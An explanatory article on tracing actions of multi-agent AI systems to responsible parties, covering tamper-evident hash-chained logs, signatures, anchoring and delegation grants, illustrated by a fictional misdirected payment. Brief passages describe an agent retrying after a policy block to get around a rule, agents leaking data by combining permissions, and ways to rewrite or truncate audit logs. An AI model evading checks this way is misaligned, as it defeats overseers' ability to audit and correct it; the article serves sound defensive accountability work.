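# Tracing the actions of multi-agent AI systems to a responsible party: tamper-evident logs, delegated authority and attribution

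## What an audit of several agents has to establish

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that chooses and carries out actions, such as calling software tools, sending messages and making payments. Companies now run several agents together, and those agents interact with other companies' agents. When something goes wrong, somebody has to work out which agent did what, on whose authority, and which person or company is responsible for the result. Engineers have taken most of their methods for this from older fields such as secure logging, access control and the formal study of causation. These methods are used to answer different questions.

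In a fictional example, Dana, a purchasing manager, may spend up to 50,000 euros with approved suppliers. A planner agent at her company receives an invoice from a supplier's agent at another company and passes it to three checker agents for a vote. Two approvals are enough. All three checkers approve, and a payer agent sends 48,000 euros to the account number on the invoice. The supplier's agent had provided the wrong number. Dana learns of the payment only when the supplier asks where its money is.

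Almost nothing here appears to break a rule. The sum is under the limit, the supplier is on the list, and the vote was unanimous.

### Agents, harnesses and the people behind them

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent by its loop: the model plans a step, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome and goes round again. A model that answers once and stops is not an agent under this definition. The software that keeps the loop turning is the harness. It converts the model's text into real actions, such as a call to a bank's payment system, and feeds the results back to the model. According to Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, a harness must supply the loop, an interface to tools, some management of what the model gets to see, and at least one control that works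 even if the model disobeys. (Testers use the same word for software that scores models on benchmarks, which is a different thing.)

The operator is the organisation that runs the agents and their harness. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Dana's company operates the planner, the checkers and the payer, which act for Dana and, through Dana, for the company. The supplier operates its own agent and is that agent's principal. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which describes an auditing system for groups of software agents and robots, uses "principal" differently, for both the agents and their human supervisors.

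The harness normally keeps the log too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging and tracing each step among a harness's standard functions. So Dana's company controls the software that records what Dana's agents did, and the supplier controls the software that records what its own agent did.

### Why a debugging log falls short

Debugging logs are adequate for a programmer hunting a bug, because nobody gains by falsifying them. But Du and Chen point out that these logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came, or whether any are missing, and that every such log becomes contestable once liability is at stake.

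Suppose the supplier says its agent sent the right account number and the planner garbled it on arrival. Dana's company produces a log showing the wrong number in the incoming message, while the supplier's log shows the right number in the outgoing one. Either company could have edited its own log afterwards, and nothing in the logs would help an outsider decide which to believe.

Inside Dana's company, one organisation can inspect and change every agent, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. Once the supplier's agent joins in, no single organisation can do this. The two firms may share an agreed set of rules, but agents that meet on the open internet may lack even those. An opinion piece that Observer published in August 2026 imagines the same problem in a chain of medical agents that runs from diagnosis through prescription and pharmacy to a delivery drone. Each company can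 at best document its own conduct, and no log records what one system passed on and what the next one received and checked. The piece suggests that the main obstacle is probably the companies' wish to avoid blame rather than engineering, since a record of the handoff would also show who was at fault.

Even an accurate log can lack evidence an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing tools often omit retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents, or represent them weakly. The paper starts from the finding an audit should produce and works back to the evidence required.

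### Five questions for the auditor

In their scheme, a defensible verdict has five parts, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: the action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, the component or chain of components responsible for it, and the guarantee that protects the record.

| Auditor's question | Term in Nian and colleagues | What the auditor needs in Dana's case |
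|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The invoice as it arrived, the three votes, and the payment with its amount and account number |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Any earlier attempts, refusals, retries and approvals around the payment |
| Did it comply with the rules? | Policy checkability | Every field that a rule refers to, such as the account number on file for the supplier |
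| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | The links from the payer back through the planner to Dana, and across to the supplier's agent |
| Can anyone trust the evidence? | Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes to the record |

A log can include every action and still be of little use. If the payer's entry reads "payment made" but omits the account number, nobody can reconstruct the payment from the log. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the log and the fraction of required fields that an auditor can recover for each action.

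An audit needs context because the same final action can have an innocent or a suspicious history. For example, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both steps but omits that a policy check blocked a first email, that the agent changed the content and tried again, and that a human approved the second version. Without those details, an auditor cannot tell a run with no blocked actions from a retry that got around the rule. Missing steps also pose an unsolved measurement problem, because a step absent from the log either never happened or was never recorded. Telling the two apart may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

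An auditor can conclude that the system complied with a rule, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not enough to decide. For example, if Dana's agents may pay a supplier only into the account on file, but no log entry includes that account, the auditor cannot tell whether they complied, however many entries there are about other matters. Nian and colleagues prove the general result, which they concede is not deep, that a rule is undecidable from a record when a field it requires is missing from every step that could have supplied it. The spending limit and the two-vote requirement are much easier to check, since they require only an amount and a count of votes. If Dana's company never made a rule about account numbers, the auditor would find no violation even if the number was wrong. The scheme also covers only rules that a machine can check, which excludes a rule such as "The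 checkers should take reasonable care."

In this scheme, responsibility belongs to a chain that may run from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service. A log that identifies only the payer records only the last link. This weakness is common. Nian and colleagues found that their own monitoring layer, which intercepts tool calls, recorded the immediate executor but not the full chain of delegation above it. When agents produce an outcome jointly, as the three checkers did, the auditor has to recover a network instead of a chain.

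The other four answers depend on the integrity of the record. Nian and colleagues grade this integrity on four levels: no protection; a log that only accepts additions; a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry; and digital signatures that outsiders can check.

The scheme has real gaps as a method for certifying systems, though they matter less if one uses its five questions as a checklist of what a record might lack. Nian and colleagues argue only informally that five dimensions suffice, and they allow that future systems may need more. They do not say how high a system must score on each measure. They tested individual mechanisms with tools they built themselves, but have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

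The same paper distinguishes three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility for violations. Dana's company could have an auditable system for years without anyone auditing it. The paper's central claim is that a system cannot be accountable without being auditable. Accountability in this sense does not include making anyone repay the 48,000 euros.

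### What a hash and a signature prove

Protecting a record relies mainly on two cryptographic tools. One is the cryptographic hash function, which takes data of any size, whether one log entry or a whole archive, and returns a short string of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives two conditions for a good one. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. The string therefore works as a fingerprint of the data. If one digit of the account number on the invoice changes, the string will also change with very high probability, according to the federal standard *FIPS PUB 180*.

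If an auditor has a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the invoice from the day it arrived, and today's file gives the same hash, the file has not changed since. The match does not show who wrote the invoice or whether its contents were correct. Anyone can compute a hash, so an operator who rewrites a log can compute new hashes to match. The original hash must therefore be stored where the operator cannot alter it.

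A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Signing software typically hashes the message and applies the private key to the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check the result, and the check fails if the message has changed. Signing does not keep the message secret. NIST's entry for *digital signature* lists evidence of origin, evidence that the data are intact, and non-repudiation, meaning the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. If the supplier's agent had signed its invoice, Dana's company could quickly settle the dispute over the garbled number by producing the signed message, since everyone could see which number the supplier's key had signed.

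The official definitions contain two qualifications that matter in a dispute. A signature provides these services only "when properly implemented", and NIST describes the signer as an entity "in possession of the private key", which could be a thief. Du and Chen assume that nobody ever steals a key, and their guarantees hold only under that assumption. A single harness may also hold the keys of all its agents. A valid signature from the second checker then proves only that the harness signed, so the auditor must still trust the operator. Nor does a valid signature show that a statement is true, since an agent can sign a message that contains a wrong account number.

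Signatures can also weaken with age. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency had pressed operators of national security systems to replace their public-key algorithms faster, although officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). In its advisory, the agency asks organisations to reissue certificates and re-sign software with new algorithms (iTnews, *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*). For hashing,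 it lists SHA-384 and SHA-512, which are already established (UA.News, *National Security Agency outlines six steps for transition to post-quantum cryptography*).

People may need audit records many years later, and signatures look like the part less likely to stay secure for that long. If a signature scheme fails, somebody could later forge convincing backdated entries, unless an outside party already holds a hash of the genuine log.

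### Acting, authorising, causing, answering

"Who was responsible?" still runs several questions together, and the payment gives a different answer to each.

The agent that acted is the payer. A decent log settles that.

The authority for the payment came from Dana and reached the payer through the planner. An auditor needs to be able to check that authority, for example through a grant, which is a signed permission stating who may do what, within which limits and until when. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual split between authority and control, in which a coordinating agent has nominal authority but sees little of how the agents below it reason, while an agent below has operational control but lacks the wider context. Neither is clearly responsible. Proof that an agent had permission to act also doesn't show that it caused the outcome. Nian and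 colleagues note that recent work on delegation addresses permission, but that tracing the cause through several delegating agents remains largely unsolved.

The supplier's agent was a cause of the loss because it supplied the wrong number, and with the right number the money would have arrived. The payer's action was also a cause. The checkers' role is harder to classify because any one of them could have voted no and the payment would still have gone through. Formal methods handle such cases by assigning a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. Fault is a separate question from cause. Du and Chen divide their findings into duty, breach, causation and harm, as negligence law does, so an auditor can report a breach that changed nothing or a cause without a breach. If the planner failed to attach a purchase order number that company rules require, it breached a duty, but the money would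 have gone astray anyway. If the payer's instructions were to pay whatever the checkers approved, it helped cause the loss without breaking any rule.

A person or an organisation has to answer for the loss, and no log entry states which one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of case studies of agent failures, discusses whether responsibility in one case lies with the agent that carried out a harmful request, the developers who gave it unrestricted command-line access, or the company that trained a model so open to manipulation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain from developer to operator, user, agent and tools, finds no link obviously responsible, and notes that attackers can design an attack to spread the blame as widely as possible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests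 that it would be lucky to find a single culprit. It also describes an instinct to look for a human scapegoat, since by convention an artificial system cannot be held responsible for its intentions. In this case the obvious candidate is Dana, who did not set any account number and never saw the invoice.

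## How a hash-chained log exposes later changes

Laboratory notebooks have numbered, sewn-in pages so that nobody can easily remove or insert one without leaving marks. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) sought similar protection for computer files, which people can alter without leaving a trace. Its main idea was to include a hash of each record in the next record. The tamper-evident logs that engineers now propose for AI agents use the same construction.

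### Building the chain

Suppose the supplier is right about Dana's payment. Its agent sent the correct account number, ending in 4417, and Dana's planner swapped two digits when it passed the invoice to the checkers. The harness at Dana's company wrote six log entries. The hashes below are invented and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
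|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice arrives: 48,000 euros, account ending 4417 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Planner sends invoice to checkers: account ending 4471 | 7c1e | a590 |
| 3 | First checker approves | a590 | 03fd |
| 4 | Second checker approves | 03fd | e26b |
| 5 | Third checker approves | e26b | 58c4 |
| 6 | Payer sends 48,000 euros to account ending 4471 | 58c4 | 91d7 |

When the harness writes an entry, it hashes the previous entry and stores that hash as a field in the new one. It then signs the new entry and adds the signature. The hash stored in the following entry covers this whole entry, including its signature.

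Hashing and signing both need a fixed serialisation, a rule that always turns the same data into the same bytes. Without one, one program might write the amount as 48000 and another as 48000.0, or they might put the fields in a different order. The data would mean the same thing, but the hashes would not match, and an unaltered log would appear to have been tampered with. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, therefore requires one canonical version of JSON, a common text format for data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids JSON's ambiguities by using a binary format with strict rules about order and numbers.

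Now an employee who wants to blame the supplier changes 4417 to 4471 in entry 1. An auditor recomputes the hash of entry 1 and gets d3a8, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so the check fails there. The signature on entry 1 fails as well, because the harness signed the old number. The employee can write d3a8 into entry 2, but that changes the hash of entry 2, and then entry 3 no longer matches. The employee has to continue these repairs through entry 6.

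The failed check shows the auditor where the log stopped being consistent, but the auditor can recover the original account number only from another copy.

### Two ways around the chain

Entry 6 is the last in the log, so no later entry contains its hash. An employee without the signing key cannot change its amount without invalidating the signature, but can delete the whole entry, and the remaining five will still pass every check. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, reports this weakness in its own log. In a short test, the log exposed forged signatures and changes to an entry's agent identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments. Deletions from the end went undetected because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

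In Sharif's format, each session ends with a closing entry that must include a combined hash of the session and should include the number of entries. A log without a closing entry looks suspicious, but an agent that crashes doesn't write one, so somebody who deletes the last few entries can blame a crash.

Dana's company, which holds both the log and the signing keys, can also change entry 1, recompute the hashes in entries 2 to 6 and sign them all again in a fraction of a second. The new log has no internal errors. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway that checks and logs agents' tool calls, and concedes that someone with full access to the audit database can do this undetected unless the latest hash is also stored outside it.

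Haber and Stornetta made time-stamps harder to forge by having one service issue them in a chain to many unrelated clients, each of whom kept a certificate. Someone who doubted a time-stamp could contact the next client in the sequence, compare the two certificates and continue along the chain for as long as it seemed worthwhile. A forger therefore needed a fake chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. A log inside one company has no such clients, so the chain alone gives little protection against changes made by the company itself.

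### What survives a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) addresses the case of an intruder who takes over the logging machine and wants to change what it recorded before the break-in. A log has forward integrity if even someone with full control of the machine cannot alter those earlier entries undetected.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of the work, set out the method. The logging machine starts with a secret key, which a trusted machine elsewhere also knows. For each entry, the logging machine uses its current key to compute a message authentication code, a kind of fingerprint that nobody can produce without the key. The code covers the latest value in the hash chain and therefore, indirectly, every earlier entry. The machine then replaces the key with a hash of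 itself and erases the old one:

next key = hash(current key)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 6 finds the key for entry 7 but cannot run the hash backwards to get the keys for entries 1 to 6. The intruder can delete those entries but cannot replace them with altered versions. When the trusted machine next receives the log, it derives all the keys from the first one and finds the damage.

The method has limits, most of which Schneier and Kelsey point out. After a break-in, the intruder controls what the machine writes to the log. An entry is also exposed if the intruder breaks in after the machine writes it but before the machine replaces its key. Cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one requires hardware that physically cannot overwrite data. The method is also less needed when the logging machine has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted one, because it can then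 send each entry there immediately, as many company systems could.

Forward integrity also helps less when the operator is the suspect. If Dana's company secretly kept a copy of the first key, it could later produce a valid code for any history it chose. An outsider has to trust that the machine erased its keys.

### Proving one entry without handing over the log

Checking a long chain is slow. If the supplier trusts only a hash from a million entries later, the supplier must process every entry in between to confirm entry 1. Dana's company must also hand over all those entries, most of which are about other business.

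Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solved this with a tree of hashes, which Ralph Merkle had already used for directories of encryption keys. For a log of 1,024 entries, the logger hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains after ten rounds in total. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, up to the root.

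Suppose the supplier already has the root. To prove that entry 1 belongs to the log, Dana's company provides the entry and ten hashes: one for the neighbouring entry, one for the next pair, one for the next group of four, and so on up the tree. The supplier combines them in the right order and compares the result with the root, without seeing the other 1,023 entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes.

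A chain is still useful because it is the simplest way to establish the exact order of events. Bayer and colleagues imagined a company that chains its own accounting records and sends a summary hash to a service, which joins these hashes from many companies into a tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a chain and a tree in much the same way for agents.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assumed that the logger may be dishonest. Auditors should therefore demand proof both that an entry is present and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw earlier. Without the second proof, the logger could build a new tree, with a new root, for every visitor. Their "history tree" keeps both proofs short, and in their benchmarks it handled more than 1,750 events or 8,000 audits per second, according to their slides. The scheme works only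 if somebody keeps the old roots and asks for the proofs.

### Anchoring, and whom to trust

Anchoring means giving a hash of the log to an outside party or recording it on a public ledger, so that others can detect later rewriting. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing the hash in a newspaper advertisement, because libraries in many places keep old newspapers on microfilm. If Dana's company had published 91d7, the hash of entry 6, on the evening of the payment, its rewritten log would end in a different hash and the supplier could point to the mismatch.

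An anchor protects only the entries already in the log when the anchor is made. Later entries can still be rewritten until the next anchor, so a company that anchors once a day has up to a day to alter them. An anchor also preserves anything false that the harness originally recorded.

Anchoring also counters equivocation, which is showing different histories to different parties. Dana's company could keep two logs that begin with the same entries but differ on the invoice, and show the supplier the one with the right number and an auditor the one with the wrong number. Each log would pass its own checks, but if the supplier and the auditor compare their logs with the same anchor, at most one will match.

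Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several kinds of anchor by what an outsider has to trust.

| Method | How it works | What an outsider must trust | What the parties must settle in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The operator signs a hash of the log and delivers it to the other party | The signing key | Whose key counts |
| Timestamping authority | An outside service signs the hash together with the time | The authority | Which authority to use |
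| Transparency log | An outside service adds the hash to a Merkle tree that others can audit | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| Public blockchain | Many computers keep a shared ledger that contains the hash | That the ledger keeps running and does not change settled entries | No intermediary |

A signed digest takes the least work of these, but it helps only if the other party receives a copy, because a company can always rewrite its log and sign a new digest. Amazon's CloudTrail, a log service for its cloud customers, uses signed digests and requires customers to trust Amazon. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, established the use of transparency logs. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft from May 2026, adapts this system to agents.

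The claim that a blockchain needs no prior agreement is a little too strong, because outsiders still have to know which ledger entries belong to Dana's company. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each operator publishes this elsewhere, for example in a signed statement. Somebody also has to keep the log available, because the ledger doesn't store it. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the blockchain against the alternatives. They say write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two parties that have agreed on an auditor. Dana's company and its supplier already do business together, so exchanging signed digests every evening would probably be enough. A public ledger makes more sense for agents whose owners have never dealt with each other.

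Bayer and colleagues showed that an early anchor also keeps old signatures useful after their scheme fails, provided that it covers the document and its signature together. People can likewise renew a time-stamp with a stronger method before the old one fails, provided that the renewal covers both the document and its time-stamp certificate. The 1991 paper had suggested renewing the certificate alone. Bayer and colleagues corrected this because, if the hash function fails, a forger could find a different document that fits the same certificate.

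### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that puts these parts together and measured what each part adds. It intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes an entry with eight fields for each one. For Dana's payment, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Example from the payment |
|---|---|
| Intent | The payer proposes to send 48,000 euros to the account ending 4471 |
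| Policy evaluation | The spending limit and the two-vote rule, the result for each, and the version of the rules |
| Human approval | None (otherwise who approved, when, and what the person saw) |
| Execution | The exact instruction that went to the bank |
| Effects | The bank's confirmation |
| Context provenance | A hash of the invoice, the earlier outputs the payer used, and whether this was a live system |
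| Code provenance | Hashes of the payer's software and tools |
| Delegation provenance | The planner as the requesting agent, the matching entry in its log, and the authority it passed on |

The recorder stores intent and execution in separate fields, so an auditor can tell whether the payer chose the wrong account or software changed the instruction afterwards. It leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this reasoning varies between models and versions and raises privacy problems, and that model providers may forbid customers to log it.

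The researchers compared five versions of the recorder, each adding one part to the previous version: plain JSON logging, the eight fields in a binary format, a hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and anchoring on a blockchain. They generated synthetic agent activity of up to 10,000 events. They then edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in the log, including the last two, and checked whether the verifier detected the changes.

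Without a hash chain, the verifier detected none of the changes. With the plain chain, it detected every reordering, as well as edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed those at the final event because no event follows it. With the Merkle tree, the verifier also detected changes to the final event, because the recorder had stored that event's hash when it closed the batch. None of these versions detected a fork, in which a second recorder continues from the same opening events with a different history. With anchoring, the verifier detected the forks at all ten positions.

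These results follow almost directly from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the code works. The Merkle tree's perfect score also depends on the attacker leaving the stored hashes alone. An attacker in full control of the machine could recompute the tree as easily as the chain, which amounts to making a fork. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that catching a truncated log after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

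The complete recorder took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event, compared with 20 for plain JSON logging. The difference was about 27 microseconds before rounding. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the recorder had to sign a transaction for the blockchain. A real deployment could do most of this work in the background.

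The cost estimate for anchoring is based on 100 transactions run on a test network to measure the computing work, for which blockchains charge a fee. At one anchor per 100 events, anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper chain built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures rely on assumed fee rates and an assumed price for Ethereum's currency, both of which fluctuate. If the agent produces one event per second, this schedule leaves at most 100 seconds of activity unanchored. Anchoring every ten events cuts that to ten seconds and raises the cost on the cheaper chain to about $23.

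The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned only that one. The comparison somewhat overstates the recorder's advantage, because the alternative was plain JSON and the researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions.

Almost all of this evidence comes from synthetic workloads. The only real agent activity was 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, used to check the timing. Those runs contained no approvals and no delegation between agents, so nobody has yet tried the delegation field on real multi-agent work. There is also no guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

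### What logging costs in practice

Other projects report similarly short times for the cryptography. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 102 microseconds for a signature and less than 15 for extending the hash chain. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the security checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, and most of that time was spent verifying signatures.

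Storage can slow log writes more than cryptography does. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured hash-chained log writes at 39 to 56 microseconds when the log was kept in memory. In two products that wrote to a database, the median write took 6.3 and 8.9 milliseconds, more than a hundred times as long, though these figures come from only 20 and 11 writes. The Agent Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to what a company should expect.

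Nian and colleagues cite measurements of Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. This includes a network round trip, a scan for risky content and a check against company policy, but the published breakdown does not list log writing separately. A remote gate can take longer. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a cloud service that only authorises calls, excluding the time requests take to reach it.

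Even the slower of these times are small next to the language model's response time, which is typically between 1 and 30 seconds according to Nian and colleagues, so speed is a poor reason to leave an agent's log unprotected. One possible exception is getting an outside time-stamp for every entry, which Sharif estimates takes 50 to 200 milliseconds each, but operators can avoid most of that delay by time-stamping entries in batches.

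### A common format, still in draft

Auditors can compare logs from different companies more easily if the logs share a format. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* proposes one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Each entry must include, among other things, the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous entry. Signatures are optional. In one example from the draft, a payment agent sends 500 pounds, and the log has separate entries for a sanctions check, the decision to approve and the payment.

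The second version, dated 19 August 2026, requires the recorder to mark each entry as written before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards can document a payment, but it cannot prove that anyone checked the payment beforehand. Sharif therefore requires an entry before any transfer of money by a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. This version also recommends that separate software, such as a gateway, write the log and sign it with its own key when agents have verified identities. If Dana's company ran that gateway too, the supplier would still have to trust the company.

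The draft is far from being a standard. It is an individual submission by Sharif, and the IETF's status page for the first version listed no official stream for it. The current version expires on 19 February 2027 unless it is updated. In a broader effort, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session to form a working group on common audit records and ways to trace authority across organisations. The IETF declined on 6 July 2026, according to the request's official history (Kühlewind, 2026). A related architecture draft remains on the IETF site as an individual submission.

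### Keeping entries confidential, and erasing them

A log detailed enough to settle Dana's dispute contains bank details, business terms and perhaps personal data. Sharif proposes keeping raw inputs and outputs out of the log and storing only their hashes. An auditor could use the log to confirm an account number supplied by someone else, but could not read the number from it. If the company lost the original data, the auditor could no longer use the log to determine which account the payer used.

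Hashing also does little to hide predictable data. Anyone who knows that an entry contains one of a few thousand account numbers can hash each number until one produces the same hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full details of each event in encrypted form. The chain and the tree contain only a short record of the event, with a hash of the details and a few readable fields such as the time and the tool's name. An outsider who cannot read the details can therefore still check that nobody has changed the log. Schneier and Kelsey achieved the same thing in the 1990s by building their chain from encrypted entries.

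The recorder derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, then derives a key for each event from the batch key. This lets a company disclose a single event, because nobody can feasibly work backwards from an event's key to the batch key. Dana's company can give the supplier only the key for the invoice entry. The supplier decrypts the entry, checks it against the hash in the log, and uses a Merkle proof to connect it to the anchor. However, if a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, whoever receives it can read the whole batch.

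Encryption also lets a company erase data without breaking the chain. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right in some circumstances to have their personal data erased, but deleting an entry would break the link to the next one. If the company destroys the decryption key instead, the details become unreadable and every hash still matches. Kodathala's gateway gets a similar result by clearing the encrypted details from old entries, keeping the entries, and logging the erasure as a new entry.

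Bindschaedler and colleagues note that destroying an event's key is not enough to keep its details unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can derive that key again. By the same logic, anyone with the master secret can derive the batch key again, but destroying the master secret would make the entire log unreadable. To erase one person's data, an operator may do better to delete the encrypted details themselves, along with every backup.

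In Sharif's design, a "tombstone" replaces the deleted entry and gives the reason and date of the deletion. The next entry's hash then no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the hash of the original, and checking software has to accept the break. Somebody could use a tombstone to remove an embarrassing entry under the pretext of a privacy request, though not to insert different content unnoticed. The tombstone keeps the original signature, which does not match the new text and so cannot confirm who ordered the deletion.

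It is unclear whether any of this satisfies the GDPR. Kodathala maintains that erasure and an unbroken audit history can coexist, and Sharif describes tombstones as compatible with the law. But Bindschaedler and colleagues make no claim of legal sufficiency and say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data, and whether the remaining fields can be linked to a person. Even after erasure, both the Agent Flight Recorder and Kodathala's gateway keep a hash of the original content, so someone who can guess the content can still confirm the guess. If Dana's company erases the invoice, the supplier can still verify that an invoice entry existed but can no longer use it to show which account number it contained.

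## Connecting an action to someone with authority to order it

An unaltered log can show that the payer sent 48,000 euros without showing that it was entitled to. A program has no authority of its own, so somebody has to give it some. In the example, the company authorises Dana, who passes part of that authority to the planner, which passes part of it to the payer.

The account number came by a different route, on the invoice from the supplier's agent, and the planner passed it on. The supplier's agent had no authority over Dana's budget, yet its invoice determined where the money went. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends tracking who gave authority to whom separately from where information came from. It also concludes that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's action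 to a human, limit it to what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards.

### Listing who acted for whom

Many online services already handle delegated access with a standard called OAuth. An authorisation server issues an access token, a credential that lets a program use a service within set permissions, known as the token's scope. An extension called token exchange lets a program present one token to obtain another, so the planner could use its own token to get a new one for the payer.

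The new token can name Dana as the person whose authority is in use and, in a field called "act", the payer as the current actor. A second "act" field inside the first can name the planner. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that this nested record lists the chain of actors but doesn't narrow their authority. The server may issue a narrower token, but the record doesn't require the payer to have less authority than the planner. If the payer's token allowed payments to anybody, the record would still correctly show Dana, the planner and the payer.

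Nested fields can record the original chain, as Muruaga and *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) both describe, so *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) goes too far in claiming that token exchange leaves no record of it. Dalugoda's objections are more practical: each exchange produces a separate token and requires the authorisation server to be reachable.

### Checking a chain of grants

A delegation chain is a series of signed grants in which each grant refers to the one it came from. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) defines the fields of such a grant. The example below fills in most of them for Dana's payment, with invented expiry dates and a spending limit. *SentinelAgent* also includes fields for the purpose of the task and the security rules that apply to it.

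| Field | Dana's grant to the planner | The planner's grant to the payer | What a checker confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Dana | Planner | The issuer received the previous grant |
| Receiver | Planner | Payer | The agent using the grant is the one named in it |
| Scope | Pay approved suppliers | Pay this supplier | The new scope lies within the old one |
| Limit | 50,000 euros | 48,000 euros | The limit has not risen |
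| Expiry | End of the month | One hour after issue | The grant is still valid and ends no later than its parent |
| Parent hash | None | Hash of Dana's grant | The hash matches Dana's grant |
| Signature | Made with Dana's key | Made with the planner's key | The signature fits the grant and the issuer's public key |

Suppose a gateway in front of the bank checks the chain before it releases the money. It first checks the payer's grant and compares it with the payment. It then uses the parent hash to find Dana's grant, checks that too, and compares the two grants. It stops when it reaches a grant that a person issued. If any check fails, it refuses the payment. Dana may have issued several grants, and without the parent hash the planner could claim to be acting under the widest one.

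Engineers call the narrowing rule attenuation. For two consecutive grants it amounts to three conditions, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

new scope ⊆ old scope, new limit ≤ old limit, new expiry ≤ old expiry

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies a stricter version. Each grant must cover exactly the same action and resource as the one before it and allow fewer further handoffs, so no chain can continue indefinitely.

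The payer can run the same checks when it receives its grant, which would expose a faulty grant before any work is done. Dalugoda recommends checking at every handoff but accepts a single check by the last agent where speed matters.

A chain can pass all these checks and still allow overspending. Prakash's limits apply to each token separately, and the checking software keeps no running total. The payer could send 48,000 euros twice, or the planner could give two payers 48,000 euros each, even though Dana may spend only 50,000. Something outside the token has to keep count. Suresh and Gao use a gateway to track how many calls remain under each grant, and their sample payment grant allows one call within 30 seconds.

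Permissions can also do harm in combination. An agent that may read confidential documents and may send email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system records what has happened in a session and blocks forbidden combinations. To test it, Muruaga inserted attack calls directly, to simulate a model that had already been manipulated. The success rate of data theft on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero. The agents' success rate at their ordinary tasks also fell, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested.

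### Three designs for the chain

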